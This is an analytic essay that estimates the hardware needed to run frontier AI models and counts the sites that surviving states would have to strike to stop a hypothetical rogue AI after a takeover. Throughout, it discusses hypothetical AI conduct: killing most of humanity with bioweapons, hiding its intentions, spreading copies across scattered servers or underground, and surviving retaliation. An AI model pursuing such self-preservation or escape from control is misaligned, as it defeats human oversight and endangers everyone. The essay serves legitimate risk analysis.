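# How much hardware a frontier AI model runs on, and how many targets retaliation would have to destroy

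## The argument about retaliation and the terms it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or many acting together, seizes control of the world from people. Some accounts of it include a surprise attack that kills most of humanity. One reply is that some armed states would probably survive such an attack and could destroy the computers the AI runs on. The strength of this reply depends partly on three quantities that anyone can estimate from public figures: how much hardware a frontier model needs, how many places hold such hardware, and how many of those places the surviving states would have to destroy before the AI stopped being dangerous. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date.

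Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published after researchers at the AI company Anthropic publicly warned that rogue AI could destroy humanity, describes two dangers: people using very powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. Retaliation against hardware matters mostly in the second case, because when a government or a terrorist group directs the AI, the victims can strike back at those people, and the computers are one target among many.

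### The scenario

The "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025, describes a version of the attack in detail. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, quotes it in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario, an AI spends about three months covering open land with factories and solar panels, then releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities in mid-2030. Once nearly everyone carries them, it triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a shorter sketch, in which an AI disperses pathogens through hacked humanoid robots and then rebuilds infrastructure under its own control and at its own pace.

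The case for retaliation starts the same way but differs on the submarines. Suppose an AI kills several billion people without warning, but a few states still have a chain of command, working weapons, and some idea of where the world's big computing centres are. They would then fire at the hardware in those centres.

That premise is much narrower than human survival, because retaliation needs survivors who are armed and in touch with one another, and an attacker has every reason to hit those people first. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer page from the volunteer project AISafety.info, reports a common view among forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that killing nearly everyone is extremely hard, because large populations live in remote and harsh places. The page replies that the AI's later industrial growth would kill them anyway. Neither point settles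 much about retaliation, since remote communities like fishing villages have no missiles. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman thought that AI analysis of sensor data might find the nuclear submarines and truck-borne missiles in time for someone to strike them. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same possibility. If that happened, nobody would retaliate and the number of targets would be irrelevant. Anyone who counts targets is therefore making the generous assumption that the weapons survive.

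The surprise attack helps the retaliators in one respect. Shulman pointed out to Patel that an AI with a weapon able to kill most people could protect its server farms just by demonstrating the weapon. A government would then have to choose between near-certain death now and a bargain that might not hold. An AI that has already used the weapon has lost much of this leverage, because states whose people are mostly dead have little left for it to threaten.

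### Two claims about the hardware

The first claim is that AI depends on a small number of huge, exposed buildings. Shulman told Patel that "there's only so many giant server farms" and that they are identifiable. Even if an AI had thorough control inside its servers, he said, people could still physically destroy them, at least until it had an industrial base that worked without humans or had gained control of human society. He expected this weakness to push an AI towards secrecy early on. Hendrycks and colleagues write that most AI computing capacity sits in large datacentres, that satellites would easily spot a big national project in the desert, and that no defence now protects an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles. On this basis, they propose deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage.

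The second claim is that a model is a file that can run in many places. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes this claim in the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). He writes that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise fabrication, but that they can run exactly the same model on physically different machines, "which makes the model immortal". *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, by Sara Brown, reports that he told a conference that year that a digital intelligence does not die with its hardware, because anyone who finds another machine that runs the same instructions can bring it back.

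Holden Karnofsky applies the idea to a whole population of AIs in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He agrees that people's ability to unplug the servers would make things harder for hostile AIs, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. If they had some property safe from shutdown, he writes, AIs could "maintain a huge population in a relatively small space (potentially underground)", or split up across many places.

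The same people make both claims. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay concedes that humans who saw the danger could attack "a few concentrated areas where most of the servers are" and drastically reduce the number of AIs. Hendrycks and colleagues describe datacentres as vulnerable, but expect that a rogue AI might spread copies of itself across scattered ones. Shulman remarked that smaller chips could be dispersed too.

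The claims do not contradict each other, because one is about how much computing capacity an attack would remove and the other is about whether anything would be left running. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of the world's AI hardware would confirm the first claim without refuting the second. Hinton's sentence contains both claims. A model does not depend on any particular machine, but in exchange it needs electricity and precisely made chips, and power stations and chip factories are large and fixed in place.

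### Weights, chips and copies

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored as a file. A model with a trillion of them, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a wallet-sized portable drive. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, but the developers of most frontier models keep theirs private. Patel suggested to Shulman that such a model would be too big to hide on a gaming computer. Shulman answered that storage is cheap and that the constraint is the chips needed to run the model.

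Training is the computation that produces or improves a model's weights, and inference is the computation that runs the finished model to produce output. Karnofsky compares training to Microsoft's spending on developing Windows, and inference to one person's cost of running Windows on a home computer.

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. One Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, about as much as a small microwave oven. Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as 2 H100e. The unit doesn't measure memory, which also matters because a model has to fit into memory before it can run.

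A node is one server, usually with eight accelerators. At full load it uses around 10 kilowatts, as much as five boiling electric kettles. A site is one or more neighbouring buildings that contain AI hardware and have the same owner or operator. As a rule of thumb, the research institute Epoch AI treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one site. A site with 100,000 H100 accelerators uses very roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes.

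A copy is one set of weights loaded on hardware and able to run. A stream is one line of work, such as a conversation or an agent's task, and one copy serves many streams at once. Shulman imagined a model whose weights take up 80 terabytes, on chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each. The weights alone would fill 1,000 chips, or 125 nodes. The model could not run on a single server, but each copy could work on a great many tasks in parallel. There would be few copies of such a model in the world, and their number would be a poor measure of how much work the AI could do.

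Writers on takeover often use "copy" for what is really a stream, and Karnofsky's best-known calculation is a case of this. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations, and that running one human-level worker takes 10^14 operations per second. Then

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work,

or about 300 million years. The computing power that trained the model could therefore run several hundred million workers for a year each, which Cold Takes puts at over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. An H100's peak is close to 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in AI work, so Karnofsky's assumption amounts to some ten workers per chip, if the chip ever ran at its peak and memory were no obstacle.

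If 99 percent of that hardware were destroyed, the rest would still run about 3 million workers, more than the whole American military. That figure is uncertain, because Karnofsky was describing a hypothetical model of around 2036. He also assumed that running it would take a tenth of the computing power in the central estimate from Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors". With the central estimate, 300,000 workers would remain. They would be limited to desk work unless they had robots. Even so, destroying most of the hardware wouldn't by itself defeat the AI.

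### Three standards of success

So the retaliating states need to decide what they are trying to achieve. They could aim for elimination, meaning that no working copy survives anywhere. They could aim for incapacitation, where copies survive but have too little hardware to run armed forces, industry or research at scale. Or they could aim for no recovery, where the AI can neither train successors nor replace lost hardware. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2025), similarly considers options meant to hinder a rogue AI, stop or slow its spread, or eradicate it.

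Elimination need not be permanent, because it covers only copies that can run. As Hinton said, if a drive with the weights survives and somebody later builds a suitable machine, the model can run again. Incapacitation is undefined until someone specifies how much hardware is too little.

The argument for no recovery rests on the short life of the equipment. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI which killed everyone tomorrow would doom itself. Datacentres need power stations that people run and repair. Graphics chips last about five to seven years, by the post's estimate, and making new ones takes a supply chain in which each step depends on a few key firms in different parts of the world, with much of the knowledge in their engineers' heads. The AI might learn to do all this itself, but it could not be sure without practising,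 and people would notice it practising semiconductor manufacture far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It might also coerce or persuade the engineers, but it would then need the cooperation of a great many people on several continents. A reader commented that the post exaggerates these problems because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side.

The objection is fair, and it applies to the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the AI has its own factories before it attacks. The AI Impacts argument then loses most of its force, and the factories join the list of targets. If the AI attacks early, while human industry is still the only industry, the attack itself does much of the damage that retaliation would aim to do, and retaliation against the largest sites speeds up a decline that was coming anyway.

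The choice of standard also determines whether a threat of retaliation could prevent the attack. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* argues that a high probability of even partial failure would deter an AI that already occupies a powerful position, since it has much to lose. Shulman doubted this. He told Patel that training constantly creates and discards instances of a model, so the resulting goals may give little weight to the survival of any one instance. Such an AI could accept enormous losses as long as some copies survived "along with the infrastructure to rebuild civilization". He added that this infrastructure would have to be very large with present technology, or else depend on technology the AI had yet to develop. If Shulman is right about the motives, a threat of incapacitation won't deter an AI that expects to rebuild, but a threat to destroy everything it could rebuild from might.

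A hypothetical world shows the effect on the target count. It has 10 large sites with 500,000 H100e each, 100 medium sites with 10,000 each, and 10,000 single servers with 8 each, scattered across universities and offices. Together they hold 6.08 million H100e. Cumulative share is the fraction of all capacity that the largest sites hold together. The top 10 sites hold 82 percent, the top 110 hold 98.7 percent, and the 10,000 servers hold the remaining 1.3 percent.

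| Standard | Assumption in the invented world | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacitation | The AI cannot run armies, industry or research on less than a fifth of the hardware | 10 |
| No recovery | Any large or medium site could train a successor | 110, plus the chip factories |
| Elimination | A single server can run a copy | 10,110 |

The number of targets grows a thousandfold from the first row to the last, even though the hardware and its locations stay the same. The assumptions in the middle column matter nearly as much, and people who agree on where all the hardware is can still reach counts that differ by a factor of about a hundred. If the AI could still do serious harm with anything over 5 percent of the hardware, incapacitation would also require destroying 78 of the medium sites, for a total of 88 targets. If a copy needed four closely linked servers, no isolated server could run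 one, and the number of targets for elimination would fall from 10,110 to 110.

### The order of the estimate

Each step below fixes what the next one has to count, so the order is not a matter of taste.

1. Choose the standard of success, and attach a number to it where it needs one. A claim that "a few dozen strikes would be enough" has no content until its author says what they would be enough for.

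2. Find the smallest useful installation. For elimination this is the least hardware that holds one copy. For no recovery it is the smallest cluster that could train a successor in a tolerable time, which may be thousands of times larger. The answer can shrink as software improves: Shulman mentioned distillation, the training of a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which carries over many of the larger model's abilities though not all.

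3. Count the installations of that size or above. Large sites are the easy part, because they are few and conspicuous. Uncertainty grows as the installations get smaller, and that is bad luck for anyone who has chosen elimination, where the small ones make up nearly the whole count.

4. Convert installations into aim points. An aim point is a single place at which someone directs a weapon. A sprawling campus may need several, and one may cover several small sites that stand close together.

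5. Allow for indirect attack and for hidden hardware. Attacks on power supply, networks or chip factories might do the work of many separate strikes. Hardware that nobody knows about pulls the other way, and no amount of firepower makes up for a missing location.

6. Work out what survives, and compare it with the standard from step 1.

The last step changes the result. If the strike on one of the 10 large sites in the invented world fails, the AI keeps 26 percent of its hardware instead of 18. That is above the one-fifth threshold, so the attack fails to incapacitate it. All 10,000 single servers together hold less than a sixth of what one large site holds, so the attacker could miss every one of them and still incapacitate the AI. Elimination, however, fails if even one server survives. If each of the 10,110 strikes had a 99.9 percent chance of success, independently of the others, about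 ten targets would still be expected to survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be roughly 1 in 25,000.

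## The least hardware that runs one copy of a frontier model

In the invented world, the number of targets to destroy depended on whether a single server could run a copy. For a real model, that depends mostly on memory. A slow chip can still run the model, but if the weights don't fit in the chips' fast memory, the chips have to fetch them from somewhere slower for every word of output, which makes the model drastically slower.

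### The memory rule

A language model produces one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token the accelerators read weights out of the fast memory mounted beside them. The same memory has to hold a record of the text so far. So a model fits if

parameters × bytes per parameter + context memory + some room for software ≤ number of chips × memory per chip.

A parameter is a single weight. Its precision is how finely the developer rounds it. A weight takes two bytes at 16 bits, one at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits, so a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits, 1.6 at 8 bits and 0.8 at 4 bits. Four bits can express only 16 different values, so programs store 4-bit weights in small blocks with a shared scaling factor, which adds a few percent to the file.

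Context memory holds intermediate results for each token of the prompt and the answer, so the accelerators don't have to recompute them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the amount as 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A stream with 100,000 tokens of context, about the length of a novel, needs 7 gigabytes with DeepSeek-V3 and 52 with Llama. All the streams on a copy share one set of weights, but each needs its own context memory, which often limits how many streams the copy can serve.

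Many very large models use only part of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. Deng and colleagues put its computation at 250 billion operations per token, about a tenth of Llama's, although Llama is the smaller model. Using fewer weights per token saves computation but not memory, because the router may pick different experts for the next token, so all of them must be kept in memory.

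### DeepSeek V4 Pro on one server

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can work out how much hardware it needs. DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026 and the official version in August. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide from the makers of a popular open-source program for running models, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are used for each token. The experts' parameters are stored at 4 bits each and the rest at 8. The preview file is about 865 gigabytes, or 0.54 bytes per parameter. The August file is 893 gigabytes because it includes a small extra module that speeds up output by predicting several tokens ahead.

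An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, so a node of eight has 1,128. The August file fits on one node, with 235 gigabytes left for context and software. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a node of eight has 640, which is too little for either file. Two linked H100 nodes would have 1,280.

The serving documentation is consistent with the arithmetic. vLLM recommends a single node of eight H200s, among other set-ups, with the context capped at 800,000 tokens to leave headroom. It lists no H100 node. Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* also gives a recipe for one H200 node, with the model's full context of about a million tokens and room for about 3.1 million tokens across all streams. The cloud company Verda found that, in an earlier generation, models above 600 billion parameters don't fit on eight H100s even at 8 bits.

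So one copy of a recent, very capable model needs one server. A server of this type is about 36 cm high, 48 cm wide and 90 cm deep, and weighs around 130 kg. It draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, and newer servers draw more. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at about 2.17 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other datacentre overhead, or about 17 kilowatts for eight chips.

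### Closed models

The developers of most closed models don't publish parameter counts, and outsiders' estimates are poor.

Elon Musk is an exception, since he announces model sizes in public. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that he told investors Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. A year later he was still predicting that Grok 5 would overtake a rival model within "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). The models his company developed in the meantime are smaller. Coinlive quotes him as saying that Grok 4.2 has about 0.5 trillion parameters and a newer base model has 1.5 trillion, and The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* gives 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7. The 1.5-trillion model is probably the base of Grok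 4.5, because it had yet to be trained on data from the coding company Cursor, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Musk's company trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor. Musk benefits from impressive numbers, but he is also one of the few people quoted on the subject who have access to the true ones. If his figures are right, size does not rise steadily from one version to the next.

Everyone else has to infer sizes from evidence such as price and speed. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was Anthropic's best model, Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gave rough estimates of about 400 billion parameters for it and 200 billion for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It said the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Such estimates depend on the seller's profit margin and hardware, which are also secret.

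Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer a model's size from how much it knows. A model can't work out facts such as the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to store them, and earlier experiments suggest a capacity of roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, tested open-weight models of known size on them, and fitted a line relating the score to the logarithm of the parameter count. Li then used that line to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, according to Alan D. Thompson's site about model sizes.

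*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran Li's code and found two serious faults. First, models lost points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative score for a tier to zero. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess a lot. The line relating accuracy to size therefore overstated how much larger a model had to be to gain each point of accuracy, and extending it to the best closed models gave enormous estimates. Second, 131 of the 1,400 questions, mostly in the hard tiers, were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys. Fixing both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. The post presents that figure only as evidence that the method is fragile, not as the right answer.

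Li agreed in a reply to the post, where he listed results under ten combinations of scoring rules and comparison models. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He wrote that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised paper gives ranges that extend about a factor of three above and below each estimate. It treats the results for heavily safety-trained models as lower bounds, since such models may refuse questions they could answer.

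The usual guess for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is 10 trillion parameters. Anthropic has published no figure, and the guess rests on even less evidence than Li's regression does, but it is useful as a large case. At half a byte per parameter, the model would take up 5 terabytes, which would fit in the 5.64 terabytes of memory on five H200 nodes. At V4 Pro's ratio of 0.54 bytes per parameter, it would take up 5.4 terabytes, so six nodes would leave more room. Alternatively, it would fill about a quarter of the memory in one modern rack, such as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, whose 72 closely linked chips have about 20 terabytes in total.

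The same sum for the other sizes, counting weights only:

| Assumed size | Where the number comes from | Weights at 4 bits | H200 nodes at 4 bits | H200 nodes at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion | GPT-5.5 after the LessWrong corrections | 0.75 TB | 1 | 2 |
| 2.1 trillion | Musk on Grok 4.7 | 1.05 TB | 1 | 2 |
| 6 trillion | Musk on Grok 5 | 3 TB | 3 | 6 |
| 10 trillion | Guess for Claude Mythos 5 | 5 TB | 5 | 9 |
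| 28.7 trillion | Top of Li's first range for GPT-5.5 | 14.4 TB | 13 | 26 |

The 2.1-trillion model fits one node only on paper, because the scaling factors and a little context would push it over the edge.

The estimates for GPT-5.5 differ by a factor of nearly 20, but this matters less for retaliation than one would expect. Thirteen nodes contain 104 chips, about a thousandth of a site with 100,000, so every large or medium site could hold the model whichever estimate is right. The uncertainty matters for small installations. An isolated server in a university basement, for example, can't run the model at full speed if that takes five linked nodes.

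### What one node can do

A copy that barely runs is not much of a threat, so how much work each node does also matters. The best public record of a live service, now old, is DeepSeek's statistics for 24 hours in late February 2025. DeepSeek was then running V3 and its sibling R1 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview*, an unofficial translation, reports 278 nodes at peak and 226.75 on average, 608 billion input tokens, 168 billion output tokens, and 20 to 22 tokens a second for each stream.

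The translation also mistakenly gives output of about 14,800 tokens a second for "each H800", which would mean per chip. DeepSeek's own summary, the *open infra index*, gives 73,700 tokens of input and 14,800 of output per second "per H800 node". The daily totals confirm that the rates are per node. Output of 168 billion tokens a day is 1.94 million a second, which takes 131 nodes at 14,800 each. The same calculation gives 95.5 nodes for input, bringing the total to 227, almost exactly the reported average. If the rates were per chip, 28 nodes would have been enough.

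At 21 tokens a second per stream, a node that produces 14,800 tokens a second serves about 700 streams. The average is nearer 410 if it includes the nodes that only process prompts. DeepSeek spread the model over groups of 18 nodes for generating output and groups of four for processing prompts, because wide spreading uses the chips more efficiently. On these figures, about seven groups of 18 generated all the output that users of DeepSeek's website, app and programming interface received that day.

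Outsiders soon matched this. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025), by the team behind the serving program SGLang, reports 22,300 output tokens a second per node on 12 nodes. The test used 2,000-token prompts, which are easier to serve than live traffic with an average context of about 5,000 tokens.

A node produces fewer tokens a second when it runs a larger model. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* tested V4 Pro on nodes of eight H20s, another chip for the Chinese market, with as much memory as an H200 but far less computing power. With two nodes linked, each produced 4,670 output tokens a second, or about 128 streams at 36 tokens a second. With four nodes linked and slower streams, each produced about 5,620 tokens a second (703 per chip), or 256 streams at 22 tokens a second. One node running a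 single stream produced 183 to 271 tokens a second, depending on the length of the input.

Long contexts cut these numbers sharply. With a million tokens in each stream, each of the four linked nodes could serve 32 streams instead of 256, and a node on its own could serve only one. Nvidia's recipe fits about three on an H200 node with the same amount of memory, so the software set-up matters, but a single server can't run hundreds of long projects at once.

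In Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumed that each chip could do the work of ten people. V4 Pro runs 16 to 32 streams per chip on rather weak chips, so his figure was reasonable if one stream can do one worker's job. That depends on the model and the job. Twenty tokens a second is several times faster than anybody types, but an agent may spend most of its tokens on reasoning and correcting its own mistakes.

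These rates can all change. Shan and colleagues found that B200 servers went from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt in the six weeks after V4 Pro's release, with the same chips and better software. They don't say whether those totals include prompts, so the totals can't be converted into a number of streams, but the relative gain is clear. If someone destroys half of an AI's hardware, the other half may soon do the original amount of work if the software still has room for this kind of improvement.

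### Slower machines

One node is the minimum for running V4 Pro at normal speed and quality. Below that, the model gets slower or worse.

The first option is to round the weights more coarsely. V4 Pro would take 600 gigabytes at 3 bits, which would leave an H100 node almost no room for context, and 400 gigabytes at 2 bits, which would fit easily. Going from 16 bits to 8 or 4 usually reduces quality only a little, especially if the developer trains the model for it. Going down to 2 tends to reduce it noticeably, and small errors add up over a long task. DeepSeek already ships most of V4 Pro at 4 bits, so it has already made most of the savings that don't reduce quality much.

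The second option is to keep the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper than the fast kind and comes in larger amounts. Mixture-of-experts models run surprisingly well this way because they use only some of their parameters for each token. V4 Pro uses 49 billion, or about 25 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a server that reads 400 gigabytes a second from ordinary memory can produce at most 16 tokens a second. A model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters for each token would need two seconds per token on the same server. Deng and colleagues report that the complete DeepSeek-V3 ran at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics card. They also mention personal computers running the older DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion parameters, at a similar speed.

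An ordinary home computer has too little memory for V4 Pro and would have to read the weights from its drive. A drive that reads 5 to 10 gigabytes a second would take three to five seconds per token, or about an hour for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The model would have the same abilities but be too slow for anything urgent.

The $10,000 server gives one user roughly the speed that DeepSeek's customers got. But it serves only one stream, and matching the output of a single H800 node would take about 740 such machines. These servers hardly matter to an attacker who only wants to incapacitate the AI, but one who wants to eliminate it would also have to target a large number of ordinary servers, most of which nobody would call AI hardware.

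The minimum may also fall with time. Li discusses a claim known as the Densing Law, which holds that the ability developers can pack into a given number of parameters doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a 100-billion-parameter model could match a 1.6-trillion-parameter one after 14 months, and at 4 bits it would fit on one H100. The example given for the claim implies a slower rate, with a 7-billion-parameter model in 2026 matching a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on a standard test. That is a doubling about every 11 months. Li found no such trend for stored facts, and this result held up in the LessWrong checks, although the size estimates did not. Future small models may therefore reason as well as today's large ones but store fewer facts, which would matter more for an AI that has to rebuild an industry than for one that writes code.

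### If an open-weight model survives

Even if the retaliating states found and destroyed every copy of a hostile closed model, open-weight models would still exist on the drives of people who had downloaded them. Estimates usually put the best of these a few months to about a year behind the best closed models, depending on the test. If a model nearly as capable as the attacker can start up on one surviving server, the retaliation may seem pointless.

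Destroying the attacker isn't pointless if the danger came from its particular goals, because a surviving open-weight model from another developer may not share them. That model might even help the survivors. The objection is much stronger if the training methods of the time tend to produce hostile goals in any sufficiently capable model, because the survivors would then face a similar threat from the remaining model.

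A few months can also make a large difference in capability. V4 Pro's official version has the same basic structure as the preview from less than four months earlier and needs nearly the same memory. vLLM reports that the official version raised the score from 12.8 to 62.7 on the programming test DeepSWE, but only from 37.7 to 42.7 on a difficult exam called HLE. If planning and carrying out a takeover resembles the programming test, a model four months behind the attacker may be far from able to repeat the attack.

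In normal times it would catch up. After an attack that killed most people and a retaliation that destroyed the big training clusters, it probably wouldn't, because nobody would be training its successor. The lag would stay the same from then on. Retaliation could then have a lasting effect even though capable models survived, as long as the surviving people also met the no-recovery standard by preventing anyone from improving those models.

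No strike could permanently eliminate a hostile AI that was open-weight or a close descendant of an open-weight model. Its weights would already be on thousands of drives before any missiles were launched, including some in the retaliating states' own laboratories. The survivors would have to settle for taking away its hardware.

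## Why training is concentrated and inference is spread out

Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips to work in sync, so developers do it at a few very large sites. Running the finished model, called inference, is easier to spread out because each copy needs only one or a few servers and doesn't need to communicate with the others. A strike on the largest sites would therefore hurt training more than inference, unless developers can spread training out too. They have been working on that for non-military reasons.

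### Why a training run wants its chips together

Training repeats a short cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. In each step, the model makes predictions about a batch of text, and software works out how every weight should change to improve those predictions, then adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. The list of changes, called the gradient, has one number for each weight, so it is about as big as the model.

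A batch is too much work for one server, so developers split it among many groups of chips. Each group holds the full set of weights and processes a different part of the batch, and the groups average their gradients before the next step begins. Google's paper *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) points out that every group has to take part in every step, so one slow or broken device can stall the whole cluster.

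For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per number, the gradient is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Swapping gradients between two sites in ten seconds would require a link of 1.6 terabits a second. A home connection of 100 megabits a second would take almost two days to send the gradient for a single step. Douillard and colleagues simulated a far smaller model, with 5 billion parameters and a step every second. The link between datacentres still had to carry 104 gigabits a second to keep the chips computing 90 percent of the time.

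Delay matters most inside each group, where the chips often split the work on each layer and exchange partial results several times per layer. Light in optical fibre takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km. If the two halves of a group were that far apart, chips training an 80-layer model with four exchanges per layer would spend 1.6 seconds of every step waiting for data. Inside a rack this delay is negligible. Builders therefore keep each group close together and send only the gradients further.

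Large clusters also have frequent hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 150,000 has a failure every three and a half minutes. Under that assumption, Douillard and colleagues calculated that ordinary training would do useful work 88 percent of the time, even with software that drops the broken part and continues with the rest. With 2.4 million chips, the figure fell to 40 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but failures give developers a reason to make groups of chips less dependent on one another, even when they are all in the same building.

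### Training across several sites

A company with enough fibre between its sites can train across them in the ordinary way. Google's 2023 Gemini technical report describes training the largest model, Gemini Ultra, in several datacentres at once and averaging the gradients between them at every step. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had joined campuses in two US states with a dedicated network so that they could work on the same training job. These are frontier-scale projects, so a frontier run no longer has to fit on one site. The companies have said much less about how much the distance slows training. An attack on one site would stop such a run, but the operator could restart it from the last saved version at the remaining sites.

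DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, works over much slower links. Each group trains on its own for a number of steps, often between 30 and 100, before exchanging results with the others. The software treats the change in each group's weights as one large gradient, averages these gradients across the groups, and applies the average with some momentum from earlier rounds. Groups that communicate every 30 steps send about a thirtieth of the data they would send if they communicated at every step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which many consumer devices train a shared model without pooling their data. It also notes that the groups' separate results combine less well than gradients averaged at every step. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, adds that the occasional exchanges are still large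 and that slow or failed participants can disrupt them.

The newer Google method deals with both problems. It splits the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one piece per step, which avoids bursts of traffic, and a central program merges whatever has arrived without waiting for every group. In the 5-billion-parameter simulation, this reduced the required bandwidth from 104 gigabits a second to 1.7, or to 0.43 if the groups rounded their updates to 4 bits.

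Google also tried the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips around the United States. The groups were spread across four regions, with links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second (Google DeepMind, 2026). The run was about as fast as the same method inside one datacentre, while ordinary training over these links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard and colleagues call the comparison with ordinary training "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a big run would arrange for more bandwidth in advance.

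The resulting models matched the quality of ordinary training in tests with up to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion. The method also worked with a mixture of two chip types in which the slowest groups ran 18 percent behind the fastest. The hardware left after a strike would be a similar mixture. If a run had eight groups at eight sites, losing one would leave the other seven training. Google designed the system for broken chips and tested it with simulated failures, so its behaviour after the loss of whole sites and the cables between them can only be inferred.

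### Training over the open internet

The most scattered runs use ordinary internet connections and servers that belong to many different people. Developers seldom publish the size of a frontier run, so a hypothetical one serves as a comparison here. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. When a model's parameter count and number of training tokens are known, 6 × parameters × training tokens is a good approximation of the operations used to train it.

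| Run | Hardware | Parameters | Operations | Yardstick run is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,000 H100s belonging to Meta | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8 times |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 servers over the internet, invited participants | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 5,000 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Up to 20 participants at a time, open to anyone | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 650 times |
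| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Open to anyone after an initial phase | 8 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 10,000 times |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest of this kind. The Pluralis run came later, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, but *Agora* (2026) reports that it used 500 billion tokens and about a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's computation.

Each Covenant participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Twenty participants with eight chips each have 160, or roughly 400 H100e. The resulting model was respectable by 2023 standards. It scored 67.1 percent on the general-knowledge test MMLU, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. The run took about 80 days, judging by the length of each round and the number of tokens. The same participants would need about 140 years for the yardstick run.

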